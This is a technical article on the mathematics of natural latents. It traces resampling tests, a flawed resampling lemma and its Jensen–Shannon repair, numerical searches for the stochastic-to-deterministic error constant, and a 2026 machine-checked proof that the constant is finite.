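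The calculation for gases is the same as for the coin, but the result is much better because a gas contains so many molecules. In a monatomic ideal gas, the kinetic energy of N atoms gives the temperature with a relative error of about √(2/(3N)). Consider two chunks of 10^18 atoms, each about 40 cubic millimetres at room conditions, and suppose we know beforehand only that the temperature is between 290 and 300 kelvin. If the chunks are independent given the temperature, they share about 22.8 bits, while the total error of the exact temperature is still 1 bit, or about 4% of the shared information.

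Physicists and neuroscientists studied the underlying quantity long before natural latents. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a series of observations. They find that as the series gets longer, predictive information can stay finite, grow logarithmically or grow as a power of the length. It grows logarithmically when there is a fixed number of parameters to learn, and *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* gives the leading term as (K/2) log N for K parameters and N observations. For K = 1, this matches the growth in the coin table.

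Bialek and his colleagues illustrate the three cases with simulated chains of a billion spins, which are like tiny magnets that point up or down. In the first chain, neighbours interacted with the same strength throughout, and there was nothing to learn from a longer stretch. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, so there was one number to learn in each stretch, and the curve was logarithmic. In the third, spins also interacted at a distance. Longer stretches revealed more and more interaction strengths, and the curve followed a power law.

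In the power-law case, the most obvious latent, the complete model, does worse than a constant latent. Suppose a batch of n observations gives A√n bits about the model. Two batches then give 1.41A√n bits, so each adds 0.41A√n bits to the other, while the two share only 0.59A√n. The total error is 141% of the shared information for every n, so more data of this kind doesn't by itself make the complete model a natural latent. A coarser summary could be better, as rounding was for the coin.

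Bialek and colleagues think this case may be crucial in real-world learning and mention hints that language belongs to it. Coins, dice and equilibrium gases are therefore favourable examples, since they have few unknowns and practically unlimited data about each.

### Testing for existence by resampling

In all of these examples, someone thought of a candidate latent and then checked whether it was natural. Failing to think of a candidate does little to show that no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell have proposed a test for whether one exists that doesn't require a candidate.

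An early version, in a discussion on *What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?*, uses genomes as its example. It replaces one genome in a large collection with a new one, drawn at random from the distribution that the other genomes imply. If the others all begin with the same sequence, so will the replacement. If a tenth of them have some mutation, the replacement will have it about a tenth of the time. After many such replacements, only highly redundant information should remain.

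Repeating this forever would be too strict. With two observables, it is the random walk from the section on exact proofs, which eventually loses all information about its starting point except the component label. If the table has no zeros, it loses all information about its starting point.

The 2023 version resamples each observable only once, by drawing a fresh value from its distribution given all the other observables. The latent X′ is the collection of these fresh values. With three batches of 500 flips, for example, one would draw a bias that fits the second and third batches, use it to generate a new first batch, and do the same for the other two. If a natural latent exists, every observable contains the latent plus some noise of its own, and resampling should replace the noise but preserve the latent.

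Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a natural latent exists if and only if X′ is one. The "if" half is trivial, but the "only if" half would provide a test, because no natural latent could exist when X′ is not one. They left open how large the errors could be.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proved a version of the "only if" half in 2024, using strong redundancy. First, the mediation error of X′ is never larger than its redundancy error, so only redundancy needs checking. Second, if some latent has mediation error m and redundancy errors of at most r, then the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9m + 7r.

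The proof of the second part has four steps. Because a natural latent exists, any one observable approximately mediates between any two others. Dropping one observable therefore loses almost no information about X′, which is weak redundancy. The natural latent then approximately mediates between X′ and the observables. Finally, each observable alone reveals the natural latent, so it reveals nearly all the information the observables together contain about X′.

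The first step needs three observables, so the proof doesn't cover the two-observable case, which most of the theory is about. According to the post, a proof for two observables would probably improve the constants 9 and 7, which it calls "unaesthetic".

The post then tries the method on the 24 noisy instruments described at the start and compares X′ with their hidden quantity θ:

| Error in bits | θ | Resampled latent X′ |
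|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The program computed X′ from the distribution of the readings alone, without access to θ, yet X′ is almost exactly as good. The table also rules out any latent for which 9m + 7r is below 2.13 bits. If m and r were equal, each would have to be at least 0.13 bits. A large gap remains between this bound and the best latents known for this system.

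We can also try the recipe on two observables, though no theorem covers that case. For two long batches of coin flips, X′ has a mediation error of about 0.21 bits and redundancy errors of about 0.5 bits each, for a total of about 1.21 bits, compared with 1 bit for the bias. For the noisy copy of a fair bit with q = 0.1, X′ has a total error of 0.51 bits, only slightly below the constant latent's 0.53 bits. X′ is a roughly accurate guide in both cases, but two examples don't show that it is in general.

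The test also requires the full distribution of every observable given the others. Finding this takes some linear algebra for normal variables, but for photographs one would need an excellent generative model to draw X′ and a way to measure the model's errors.

### Real data and trained networks

No published work appears to report the three errors of a natural latent for real data or for the internals of a trained network. The existing figures come from distributions specified by hand, such as the coin and the 24 instruments.

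The closest attempt was an image editor that Wentworth and Lorell worked on for three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024, according to *The Plan − 2024 Update*. They tried to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network, so that a user could edit a picture by changing them. They hoped these latents would match human concepts better than the variables in earlier editors did. They deliberately tried the easiest and hackiest option at each step, and the result "did not work very well".

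This is hard to count as evidence against natural latents, because the method was meant to be quick and the post does not report any latent's errors. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that they had learned little from the project and that it had been a mistake. In the comments, Wentworth wrote that it had succeeded about as well as an earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits, which he had described as successful. But this time, he wrote, the aim was something like moving one person's head, rather than moving anything in any natural way.

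They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, where a good set of natural latents could identify which large-scale quantities a simulation should track. By the end of 2024, that work had produced nothing notable. A year later, Wentworth wrote that their main focus had moved from natural latents to finding the next piece of the theory.

A reader of the resampling post asked how one would find natural latents in Llama, a family of language models. Wentworth expected that people would first find some internal signal by whatever method they liked, then check whether it met the natural latent conditions for some choice of observables. He called it "a big open question" whether that check should rely on samples or on an analysis of the network's mechanism.

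*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching ordinary datasets for three measured variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of the three is then a stochastic natural latent for the other two, because the three mediation conditions are the same as one mediation condition and two stochastic redundancy conditions. This would avoid having to invent a latent. The post describes the test as relatively easy but gives no results from running it.

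## Hand-written proofs from stochastic to deterministic latents

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted a bounty for a proof of the following conjecture. Suppose some latent satisfies mediation and stochastic redundancy, with each of its three errors at most ε. Then some latent, not necessarily the same one, satisfies mediation and deterministic redundancy, with each error at most a small multiple of ε. A factor of 2 or 3 would have been fine. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones, and the factor had to be the same for every distribution.

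### Rounding off a latent

The obvious approach is to keep the part of the latent that the observables determine and discard the rest. This works well for the two batches of 1,000 coin flips. Grouping the head counts into 16 ranges gives a deterministic latent whose total error is about 1.3 times the stochastic error of the exact bias.

A general proof would have to show that every distribution has a good place to stop rounding. Removing a digit makes the latent easier to work out from either observable, but leaves more of the dependence between the observables unexplained. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either k or 1 − k, with equal probability, and X1 and X2 are single flips. The latent is one bit, which we can only keep or drop. Keeping it gives a total deterministic error of 2h(k), where h is the entropy of a biased coin, and dropping it gives 1 − h(2k(1 − k)). For k below one half,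 keeping the bit is better only if k is less than about 0.05. A general method has to switch from keeping information to dropping it at roughly the right point in every distribution.

Most latents don't have digits, either. One can instead group the values λ that imply similar distributions P(X1,X2|λ). If the distributions within each group are similar enough, the group label mediates almost as well as the original latent. The hard part is to show that X1 and X2 each nearly determine the label. Two values with almost identical implied distributions can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and X1 alone may not be enough to tell which side is right.

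Rounding the stochastic latent does not always give the best deterministic latent. For the noisy copy with q = 0.1, the latent that tosses a coin when the bits differ has only two values, so rounding either leaves it unchanged or makes it constant. A copy of X1 does better than both by the deterministic standard, but it is not a function of the original latent.

It would be enough to find a function of the observables, Γ, that carries as much information as Λ does about X1, about X2 and about the pair. Its mediation error would equal that of Λ, and its deterministic redundancy errors would equal Λ's stochastic ones, since

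H(Γ|X1) = H(Γ) − I(Γ;X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1)

An exact match is not always possible. For the noisy copy, the best deterministic total is 0.469 bits, while a stochastic latent achieves 0.377. Some information therefore has to change, and the difficulty is again to bound how much.

### Resampling and merging

In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell used a less direct approach. They first resampled the latent so that one redundancy condition held exactly, then merged values of an optimised latent until only a deterministic label remained. They assumed, mainly for convenience, that every combination of values of X1, X2 and Λ has positive probability.

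Resampling replaces Λ with a fresh draw, Λ′, from P(Λ|X2). Λ′ is then independent of X1 given X2, so I(Λ′;X1|X2) is exactly zero. To bound the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;X2|X1), Wentworth and Lorell relied on a lemma from their post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). According to the lemma, this error is at most 9ε if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε.

The same lemma seemed to cover mediation, thanks to a symmetry. In each of the three stochastic conditions, one of the variables X1, X2 and Λ makes the other two independent. After resampling, X1 and Λ′ depend on each other only through X2, so one could equally well treat X1 as the redrawn variable. Swapping X1 and Λ in the lemma then bounds the mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ′), again by 9ε.

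The merging stage uses a Pareto optimal latent that is at least as good as Λ′ on all three errors. Pareto optimal means that no change can reduce one error without increasing another. Λ′ has zero error given X2, so the new latent must too.

Wentworth and Lorell then treated the Pareto-optimal latent as the minimum of a weighted sum of the three errors and set the derivative to zero. Let a be the weight on the remaining redundancy error and c the weight on the mediation error. If two latent values λ and μ can both occur when X1 = x1 and X2 = x2, the result simplifies to

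a log [P(λ|x2)/P(μ|x2)] = (a + c) log [P(λ|x1)/P(μ|x1)] + constant

The left side depends only on x2 and the right side only on x1. Every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, so both sides must be constant. The ratio P(λ|x1)/P(μ|x1) is then the same for every x1, and by Bayes' rule λ and μ imply the same distribution over X1.

Merging such values can't raise a redundancy error, and it leaves the mediation error unchanged because the merged latent carries as much information about X1 as before. After all the merges, each value of X2 is compatible with only one label, so X2 determines the label. The uncertainty about the label given X1 then equals the label's stochastic redundancy error. The result is a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 9ε for mediation, 9ε given X1 and zero given X2.

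This looked like the exact case, with the same kind of blocks and labels, even though no exact natural latent exists here. Wentworth and Lorell called it "a big and very welcome surprise". The proof doesn't show how to construct the label, because it doesn't specify how to find the Pareto-optimal latent. In a comment, one of them suggested starting from Λ′ and improving it in some direction until it can't be improved. He also explained that the exact redundancy condition was essential. When they had optimised latents numerically without it, the latents often lacked the structure needed for merging.

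### The mistake in the resampling lemma

The lemma's proof begins by shrinking the errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p and otherwise equal a constant value that Λ never takes. Observing the constant gives no information, so each error of Γ is p times the corresponding error of Λ. The ratio between the errors before and after resampling stays the same, so it seems enough to prove the bound for arbitrarily small errors.

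For two distributions that are close together, the KL divergence in natural-log units is approximately

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)²

The sum is the squared straight-line distance between the two lists of square roots, known as the squared Hellinger distance. It is easier to work with than the KL divergence because straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality. The proof goes from P(Λ|X2) to P(Λ|X1,X2), then to P(Λ|X1), and then to P(Λ′|X1). Each step is at most √(ε/2) long on average, so the total distance is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this distance and doubling the result gives a bound of 9ε.

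The approximation, however, requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for each outcome, and shrinking the errors doesn't change the ratios. Suppose P gives some outcome a probability of z, and Q gives it z/100. As z goes to zero, the difference disappears, but P's probability is still a hundred times Q's. The KL divergence is about 3.6z, while the approximation gives about 1.6z, however small z is.

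Gillen explained this in October 2025, in a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. He and Harwood had been studying the proof, hoping to improve the factor of 9, and they estimated that finding the flaw took them about 20 hours. Their numerical counterexample had a resampled error more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. Nearly all the probability was on one outcome, so the result looked like a rounding error, and one of them spent a full day looking for a bug before they checked it with high-precision arithmetic. Wentworth and Lorell had also come across similar cases and dismissed them as numerical error.

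With Lorell's help, they soon found a family of distributions in which the ratio grows without limit, so replacing 9 with a larger constant would not work. One test case used probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹.

The problem also occurs in a much simpler system of two alarms. Both ring with probability c, only the second rings with probability c, and otherwise both are silent. Let X1 and X2 be the states of the first and second alarms, and let Λ be a copy of X1. Then the mediation error is zero, and so is the redundancy error given X1. The redundancy error given X2 is 2c bits, because when the second alarm rings, the first is equally likely to be ringing or silent.

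Resampling from X2 replaces Λ with a coin toss whenever the second alarm rings. Someone who knows only that the first alarm is silent would give Λ′ = "ringing" a probability of about c/2. Learning that the second alarm is ringing would raise this to one half. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 1/c, and the KL divergence includes the logarithm of this factor.

| c | Redundancy error of Λ given X2 | Redundancy error of Λ′ given X1 | Ratio |
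|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 1.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |

The ratio is roughly ¼ log2(1/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. This table contains zero probabilities, which the lemma excludes, but replacing them with small enough positive ones changes the errors as little as we like. Resampling from X1 would leave this latent unchanged. Resampling from either variable fails if we take two independent pairs of alarms, swap X1 and X2 in one pair, and let the latent copy the alarm that rings less often in each pair.

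The alarms don't refute the conjecture, because the copy of X1 is already a deterministic natural latent with a total error of 2c bits. Resampling only makes that latent worse.

Before the flaw was found, a numerical search seemed to support the lemma. Wentworth and Lorell looked for the largest possible ratio of the resampled error to the sum of the original redundancy errors and found about 4, below the 4.5 they thought they had proved. In the alarm example, that ratio reaches 4 only when c is about 1 in 48,000. A search can easily miss logarithmic growth this slow, especially if the researchers discard extreme cases as numerical noise.

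### What survived

A few updates into the discussion, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory at over 80%. The damage was smaller, because their September 2025 theorems never convert a stochastic latent into a deterministic one and so still stood. They did have to withdraw the remark, in their online introduction to the paper, that they could now write it with deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality".

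The exact case didn't depend on the lemma either, and nor did the 2024 theorem about redrawing every observable given the others.

The merging calculation is correct for latents that satisfy one redundancy condition exactly and minimise a weighted sum of the errors, with positive weights on the other two errors. But a Pareto-optimal latent need not minimise any such sum, so this half of the proof has a gap as well.

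Merging does not always work, and the noisy copy with q = 0.1 is a counterexample. Let the latent be X2 flipped with probability 0.1. Its redundancy error given X2 is zero, and its other two errors are 0.211 bits each, for a total of 0.422 bits. If merging always worked, it would turn some Pareto-optimal latent at least as good as this one into a function of X2 with a total error of at most 0.422 bits. But for this distribution, every function of the observables has a total error of at least 0.469 bits, by the earlier argument about cutting a ring of four outcomes.

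The latent here doesn't minimize the weighted sum of errors, whatever the weights, because it satisfies the redundancy condition exactly. A small change to the latent adds a redundancy error proportional to the square of the change, but can reduce the other errors in proportion to the change, so a small enough change lowers the sum. Repairing the resampling lemma would therefore not have been enough to complete the proof.

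### Changing the measure of error

Wentworth and Lorell first considered keeping the KL divergence but summing over the latent before comparing distributions. Errors would then concern only predictions about the observables, not anything internal to a mind. Gillen asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial. It does, because the redundancy diagram corresponds to the distribution P(X1,X2)P(Λ|X1), and summing over Λ gives back P(X1,X2). The error would therefore be zero for every latent.

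On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a proof that resampling does work under a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it for two distributions U and V, take their average, M = (U + V)/2, and then average the KL divergences from each of them to M:

JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between U and V and then draws a sample from the one chosen. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information the sample gives about the coin toss, so it is at most 1 bit.

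Let ε1, ε2 and εmed be the Jensen–Shannon errors of Λ for the redundancy condition given X1, the redundancy condition given X2, and mediation. If one resamples Λ from X1, the new latent has

- a redundancy error of zero given X1
- a redundancy error of at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)² given X2
- a mediation error of at most (2√ε1 + √εmed)²

Each of these is at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + εmed).

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance: it is symmetric, and going through an intermediate distribution is never shorter than going directly. The path argument that failed for the KL divergence is therefore valid here at any scale, without approximation. For the redundancy error, the path starts at the resampled distribution, P(X1,X2)P(Λ|X1). It goes to the original distribution, a distance of at most √ε1, and then to the original distribution with Λ redrawn from X2, a distance of at most √ε2.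 The last leg ends at the resampled distribution with Λ redrawn from X2. Its length is at most √ε1, because the original and resampled distributions are at most √ε1 apart and applying the same random operation to both can't move them further apart. The total length is at most 2√ε1 + √ε2. When the original errors all equal ε, squaring this gives 9ε, the same factor as in the failed lemma.

Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, resampling causes no problem in the alarm example. As c goes to zero, the original redundancy error is about 0.62c bits and the resampled error is about 0.56c bits, so the ratio of resampled to original error approaches about 0.9. An outcome's contribution to the divergence stays bounded even when one distribution gives it a probability of one half and the other gives it almost none.

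This didn't settle the original conjecture, which is about KL errors. A small KL error guarantees a small Jensen–Shannon error, but the converse is false. In the alarm example, the resampled latent's Jensen–Shannon error stays below c bits, while its KL error exceeds any fixed multiple of c for small enough c. The theorem also covers only resampling. The merging stage already had a gap, and because it used derivatives of KL errors, it doesn't carry over unchanged to Jensen–Shannon errors.

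Lorell was unsure whether to move the whole theory to the new measure. KL errors have a direct meaning as the extra bits someone needs when using a wrong model. Switching would also mean proving other results again, because Wentworth and Lorell rely heavily on the fact that KL errors add up across independent variables.

### Applying both redundancy conditions in turn

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell did prove one result about redundancy that keeps the KL divergence. They found the proof after some back and forth with a language model. Let P be the joint distribution of the observables and Λ, and define three altered versions of it:

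- Q: redraw the latent from its distribution given X2.
- S: redraw the latent from its distribution given X1.
- R: redraw it given X2, and then redraw the result given X1.

Then

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S)

The terms on the right are the two stochastic redundancy errors of Λ. So if we force a latent to satisfy both conditions, one after the other, the final distribution differs from the original by at most the sum of the two errors, with no factor of 9 or any other multiplier.

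The proof takes two steps. In both S and R, the latent depends on the observables only through X1, and S is the closest such distribution to P. This makes the divergences add exactly:

D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R)

Redrawing the latent given X1 turns P into S and Q into R. Applying the same operation to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q).

Repairing the lemma would require a bound on D(Q‖R), the redundancy error of the *resampled* latent given X1. The theorem instead bounds D(P‖R), which averages over P rather than Q. For the alarms, D(P‖R) is about 1.72c bits, within the limit of 2c. The large contribution to D(Q‖R) comes from the case where only the second alarm rings and the latent has the value "ringing". This case has probability c/2 under Q but never occurs under P, because the original latent is a copy of the first alarm.

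Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a similar theorem about any set of diagrams. Lorell's numerical tests refuted the general version. A version that combines one redundancy condition with mediation passed the tests, but their proof covers only the two redundancy conditions.

### Lower bounds on the stochastic error

Harwood and Gillen then looked for a proof that avoids converting one latent into another. They wanted a lower bound on the stochastic error, though the example of strings sharing k bits rules out such a bound in general. Harwood also proved, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, that any latent that is a function of the observables has deterministic redundancy errors of at most H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2). Given X1, the only remaining uncertainty about such a latent comes from X2.

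They first assumed that all three stochastic errors were small and tried to derive a contradiction from the inequalities, but failed. They then tried to write a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. For example, a latent that takes the common value of two bits X1 and X2 when they agree, and is a coin toss when they differ, is a fifty-fifty mixture of copying X1 and copying X2. If the error of a mixture were always at least a fixed fraction of the average error of its components, a good stochastic latent would contain a good deterministic one.

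The standard inequality goes in the wrong direction, because the KL divergence is convex and the redundancy error of a mixture is therefore *at most* the average error of its ingredients. For the noisy copy with q = 0.1, the redundancy errors given X1 are 0 for copying X1 and 0.469 bits for copying X2. Their average is 0.235 bits, which is larger than the mixture's error of 0.186 bits.

"Reverse" inequalities limit how far a mixture's error can fall below the average error of its ingredients, but Harwood and Gillen found that the resulting factor could grow without limit. No constant factor works for all mixtures, because mixing "report X2" and "report the opposite of X2" in equal parts gives a pure coin toss with zero redundancy error, although each ingredient has an error of 0.469 bits given X1. The approach also does not cover mediation, where even the standard inequality fails. Copying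 X1 and copying X2 both mediate exactly, but their mixture has a mediation error of 0.004 bits.

In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen described the conjecture as "tantalizingly within reach" and suggested that an automated theorem prover might prove it within a year or two. Lorell had a machine-checked proof seven months later, though it didn't repair the August 2025 proof.

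## Numerical searches for the worst case

For any finite table of probabilities, let D be the smallest total error of any deterministic natural latent and S the smallest total error of any stochastic one. If the table has an exact natural latent, D and S are both zero and D/S is undefined. Otherwise, D/S is at least 1, because every deterministic latent is also a stochastic one with no larger error. Let C be the smallest number that D/S never exceeds across all tables without an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture, stated for total errors, is that C is finite.

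A numerical search for C needs an outer loop that varies the table and an inner loop that looks for the best latent of each kind. Any ratio that the search computes correctly is a lower bound on C. The search can't give an upper bound, because it can't visit every table.

### Two bits with even marginals

Harwood and Gillen ran such searches for their January 2026 study. They began with a binary latent and binary observables, with each observable equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table is then a noisy copy of a fair bit, and D is the smaller of 1 − h(q) and h(q), as before.

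S is harder to find. A binary latent has four parameters, namely its probability of being 1 given each of the four outcomes. Mathematica, a program for symbolic algebra, couldn't minimise the total error over all four, so the first step was to minimise it numerically and look for patterns. For q of at least 1/4, the best latent was independent of the observables, which makes it equivalent to the constant latent. For smaller q, the best latent was a coin toss when the two bits differed. When they agreed, it differed from their common value with some probability t.

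That leaves one free parameter. Let e = (1 − q)t + q/2, which is the chance that the latent differs from X1. The total stochastic error is then

4h(e) − 3(1 − q)h(t) − 3q − h(q)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

4 log[(1 − e)/e] = 3 log[(1 − t)/t]

One solution is always t = 1/2, where the latent is pure noise. It is a minimum when q is above 1/4 and a maximum when q is below 1/4, which explains where the constant latent stops being optimal. Dividing out this solution leaves a degree-six polynomial equation in t, and one of its roots gives the optimal latent.

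| q | Best deterministic total | Best known stochastic total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.281 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

Harwood and Gillen put the peak ratio at 1.81792. It occurs at a noise level of q ≈ 0.11, where the constant latent and the copies of X1 and X2 all have an error of half a bit. A deterministic latent can carry only a whole bit or nothing, while the stochastic latent can carry part of a bit. With t = 0.051, the stochastic latent's mediation error is 0.072 bits and each redundancy error is 0.102 bits.

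They called this result "almost" a proof for binary observables with even marginals. They had shown that any small change to the four parameters makes the latent worse, so it is a local minimum. To show that it is the global minimum, they would still have to check every other point where the derivatives vanish, which they presumed wouldn't be too hard.

Another gap is that the calculation allows the latent only two values, while by Csirmaz's bound a table with four cells might need a latent with up to seven values. A better latent, whether with two values or more, would lower S and raise the ratio, so 1.818 is only a lower bound on the worst case, even for this small family of tables.

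The other half of the study was a failed attempt to bound the stochastic error from below for all tables at once. It looked promising because the curves for S and D rise and fall together as q varies, although S peaks nearer q = 0.14. If the local minimum is global, S is at least D/1.82 for these tables. This is the kind of bound the attempt was meant to produce, but it comes from calculating S explicitly, which nobody knows how to do for a general table.

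### Larger tables

Uneven marginals changed the two-bit curves but didn't seem to raise the peak. The remaining worry was that observables with more values might allow larger ratios.

Combining small independent examples doesn't produce a worse ratio. If a table consists of several independent pairs, its best stochastic total is the sum of the pairs' best stochastic totals, by the additivity result of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran. Its best deterministic total is at most the sum of the pairs' best deterministic totals, because one can always combine the best deterministic latent for each pair. The ratio for the whole table is therefore no larger than the worst ratio among the pairs, so a worse case needs some structure that doesn't split into independent pieces.

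Harwood and Gillen searched 3×3 tables with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next table to try. For each table, an inner loop looked for the best stochastic and deterministic latents. This and other automated searches took tens of hours of computing, and the largest ratios clustered around 1.79.

The search over 3×3 tables levelled off at a ratio of 1.79, which should have raised suspicion because 2×2 tables were already known to reach 1.818. Any 2×2 table is also a 3×3 table in which the third value of each observable has probability zero, and nearby tables with small positive probabilities have nearly the same ratio. The true maximum for 3×3 tables is therefore at least 1.818.

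The likely cause is the inner loop, where the optimiser often got stuck in local minima. At a local minimum, no small change improves the latent, but a better one exists elsewhere. This problem quickly got worse as the tables grew. Even the number of deterministic latents grows fast, with 15 ways to sort the outcomes of a 2×2 table into groups, 21,147 for a 3×3 table and about 10 billion for a 4×4 table. The best stochastic latent has to be found in a continuous space, which for a 3×3 table can have up to 99 dimensions if we allow as many latent values as Csirmaz's bound does.

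If the program gets stuck and misses the best deterministic latent, it overestimates D and reports a ratio that is too high. This happened a few times in the 3×3 search, and a closer look exposed the mistakes. If the program misses the best stochastic latent, it overestimates S and reports a ratio that is too low. These mistakes tend to go unnoticed, because nobody rechecks a table that looks unremarkable. A search with an unreliable inner loop is therefore biased towards supporting the conjecture.

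### An example built from exclusive-or

One proposed example seemed to have a much larger ratio. A reader of the bounty post combined three random bits with exclusive-or, an operation that gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. X is 1 with probability 0.9. Z copies X with probability 0.44 and is otherwise a fresh draw from the same distribution. Y is a fair coin flip. The observables are

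A = X ⊕ Y and B = Z ⊕ Y

and the candidate latent is Y. The reader first thought that A and B were independent given Y. Someone else pointed out that they aren't, because X and Z are related. The reader conceded the point, recalculated, and found that the main claim still held. Taking the largest of the three errors in each case, every deterministic latent on the reader's list had an error more than five times that of Y. The list included the three hidden bits, the two observables and some exclusive-or combinations.

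The observables A and B are each a fair bit, and they differ exactly when X and Z differ, which has probability 0.1008. They are therefore the familiar pair of a fair bit and its noisy copy, with q ≈ 0.1. The latent Y is a coin toss when A and B differ, and it is the opposite of their common value about 94% of the time when they agree. Apart from swapped labels, this is the t = 0.055 member of the family that Harwood and Gillen later studied.

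The reader then found a better deterministic latent, which indicates whether A and B are both 1. It splits the redundancy error evenly between the observables, whereas a copy of A puts all of the error on one of them. This halves the largest error and hardly changes the total.

| What is compared with Y | Measure | Deterministic error | Error of Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best latent on the reader's first list | Largest error | 0.469 | 0.091 | 5.1 |
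| Whether A and B are both 1 | Largest error | 0.236 | 0.091 | 2.6 |
| Copy of A | Total error | 0.472 | 0.271 | 1.7 |

All three rows concern the same pair of observables. The value of 5.1 came partly from an incomplete list of latents and partly from the choice of measure. This example is slightly less extreme in total error than the one at q = 0.11.

Ratios of largest errors therefore can't be compared directly with ratios of total errors. A total is between one and three times the largest error, so switching measures can change a ratio by up to a factor of three in either direction. For a single table, a ratio of 5 between largest errors is compatible with a ratio of totals as low as 5/3. The factor of 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* also applies to the largest error. It guarantees only a factor of 27 on the total, since each of the three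 errors could be 9ε.

The reader also reported that a hill-climbing search easily found other distributions of X, Y and Z with ratios above 5, even after adding "both are 1" and "at least one is 1" to the list. The list still omitted some functions of A and B, so these ratios may also be too high. But the example is a useful test for any method of removing randomness from a latent, because many early attempts on the bounty problem tried to round the latent to fewer values, and Y already has only two.

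### Lower bounds above the search results

By the end of 2025, Gillen had spent much of a week looking for counterexamples, partly by hand, and in every case he tried the deterministic error stayed within a factor of two of the stochastic error. When Lorell announced the machine-checked proof in August 2026, he added that tests during its development suggested a true constant of about 1.838. He wrote that this number "kept showing up everywhere" and that Harwood and Gillen had found roughly the same one.

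This figure for C was too low. In the discussion that followed, a reader who doubted it gave a formal proof that C is greater than 1.937. Later results raised the lower bound to 1.948 and then to 1.96. A further proof showed that C is greater than 2, which ruled out the guess that it was exactly 2.

Proving a lower bound on C takes a specific table, an upper bound on S, and a lower bound on D. The bound on S is easier because it needs only one good stochastic latent, while the bound on D has to cover every deterministic latent for that table. The proof that C exceeds 2 uses an explicit distribution on a circle of 30 points. A computer checked the numbers with exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so rounding can't produce a false result.

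Distributions on a circle are sensible candidates for bad cases. Suppose X1 is a random point on a large circle and X2 is a point near it. A deterministic latent can divide the circle into arcs, but some pairs will straddle the boundaries wherever they are placed. A stochastic latent can blur the boundaries. Two bits are too few to show much of this effect, because there are only a few ways to group four outcomes.

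The earlier example of two very precise instruments shows the size of the effect. Its best stochastic total is about 0.623 bits. To get a deterministic latent, we can cut the range of one reading into equal cells. If a cell is w times as wide as the standard deviation of the difference between the readings, the total error in bits is approximately

log2 w − 2.05 + 5.21/w

The first two terms are the dependence that the cell label leaves unexplained minus its redundancy error, and they grow with the width. The last term is twice the uncertainty about the label for someone who sees only the other reading, and it shrinks with the width. The best width is about 3.6 standard deviations, which gives a total of 1.25 bits and a ratio of almost exactly 2. This simple example, with no extreme probabilities, suggests a larger constant than any of the searches over small tables did. It doesn't prove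 anything about C, since some other deterministic latent might do better than equal cells.

The searches correctly suggested that the conjecture was true, but the constant they suggested was wrong. Their failure to find a ratio above 1.82 was decent evidence about tables with two or three values per observable, subject to the reservations above, but much weaker evidence about tables with 30 values, where the same kind of search would have been hopeless. The agreement between Harwood and Gillen's figure and Lorell's added less evidence than it seemed to, because two searches that miss the same cases will tend to agree.

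A numerical search can miss the fact that a ratio has no upper limit. This had already happened with the broken resampling lemma, where real counterexamples were mistaken for numerical error. A search over tables of moderate probabilities would never reach such cases, and a search that did would need high-precision arithmetic to recognise them. So before August 2026, the searches could not rule out that C was infinite.

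## The machine-checked proof and its constant

On 11 August 2026, a year after the failed hand-written proof, David Lorell published a proof that C is finite. The theorem covers any observables X1 and X2 with finitely many values. It guarantees a function Γ of the observables such that every latent V satisfies

H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) + I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ C × [I(V;X1|X2) + I(V;X2|X1) + I(X1;X2|V)]

The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of V as a stochastic one. The same C works for every table, however large. Proving this is the hard part, because the argument from the exact case already gave a constant for each table separately. The theorem also requires a single Γ to work for every V. This adds no difficulty, because a finite table has only finitely many functions to choose from, so Γ can be the one with the lowest total error.

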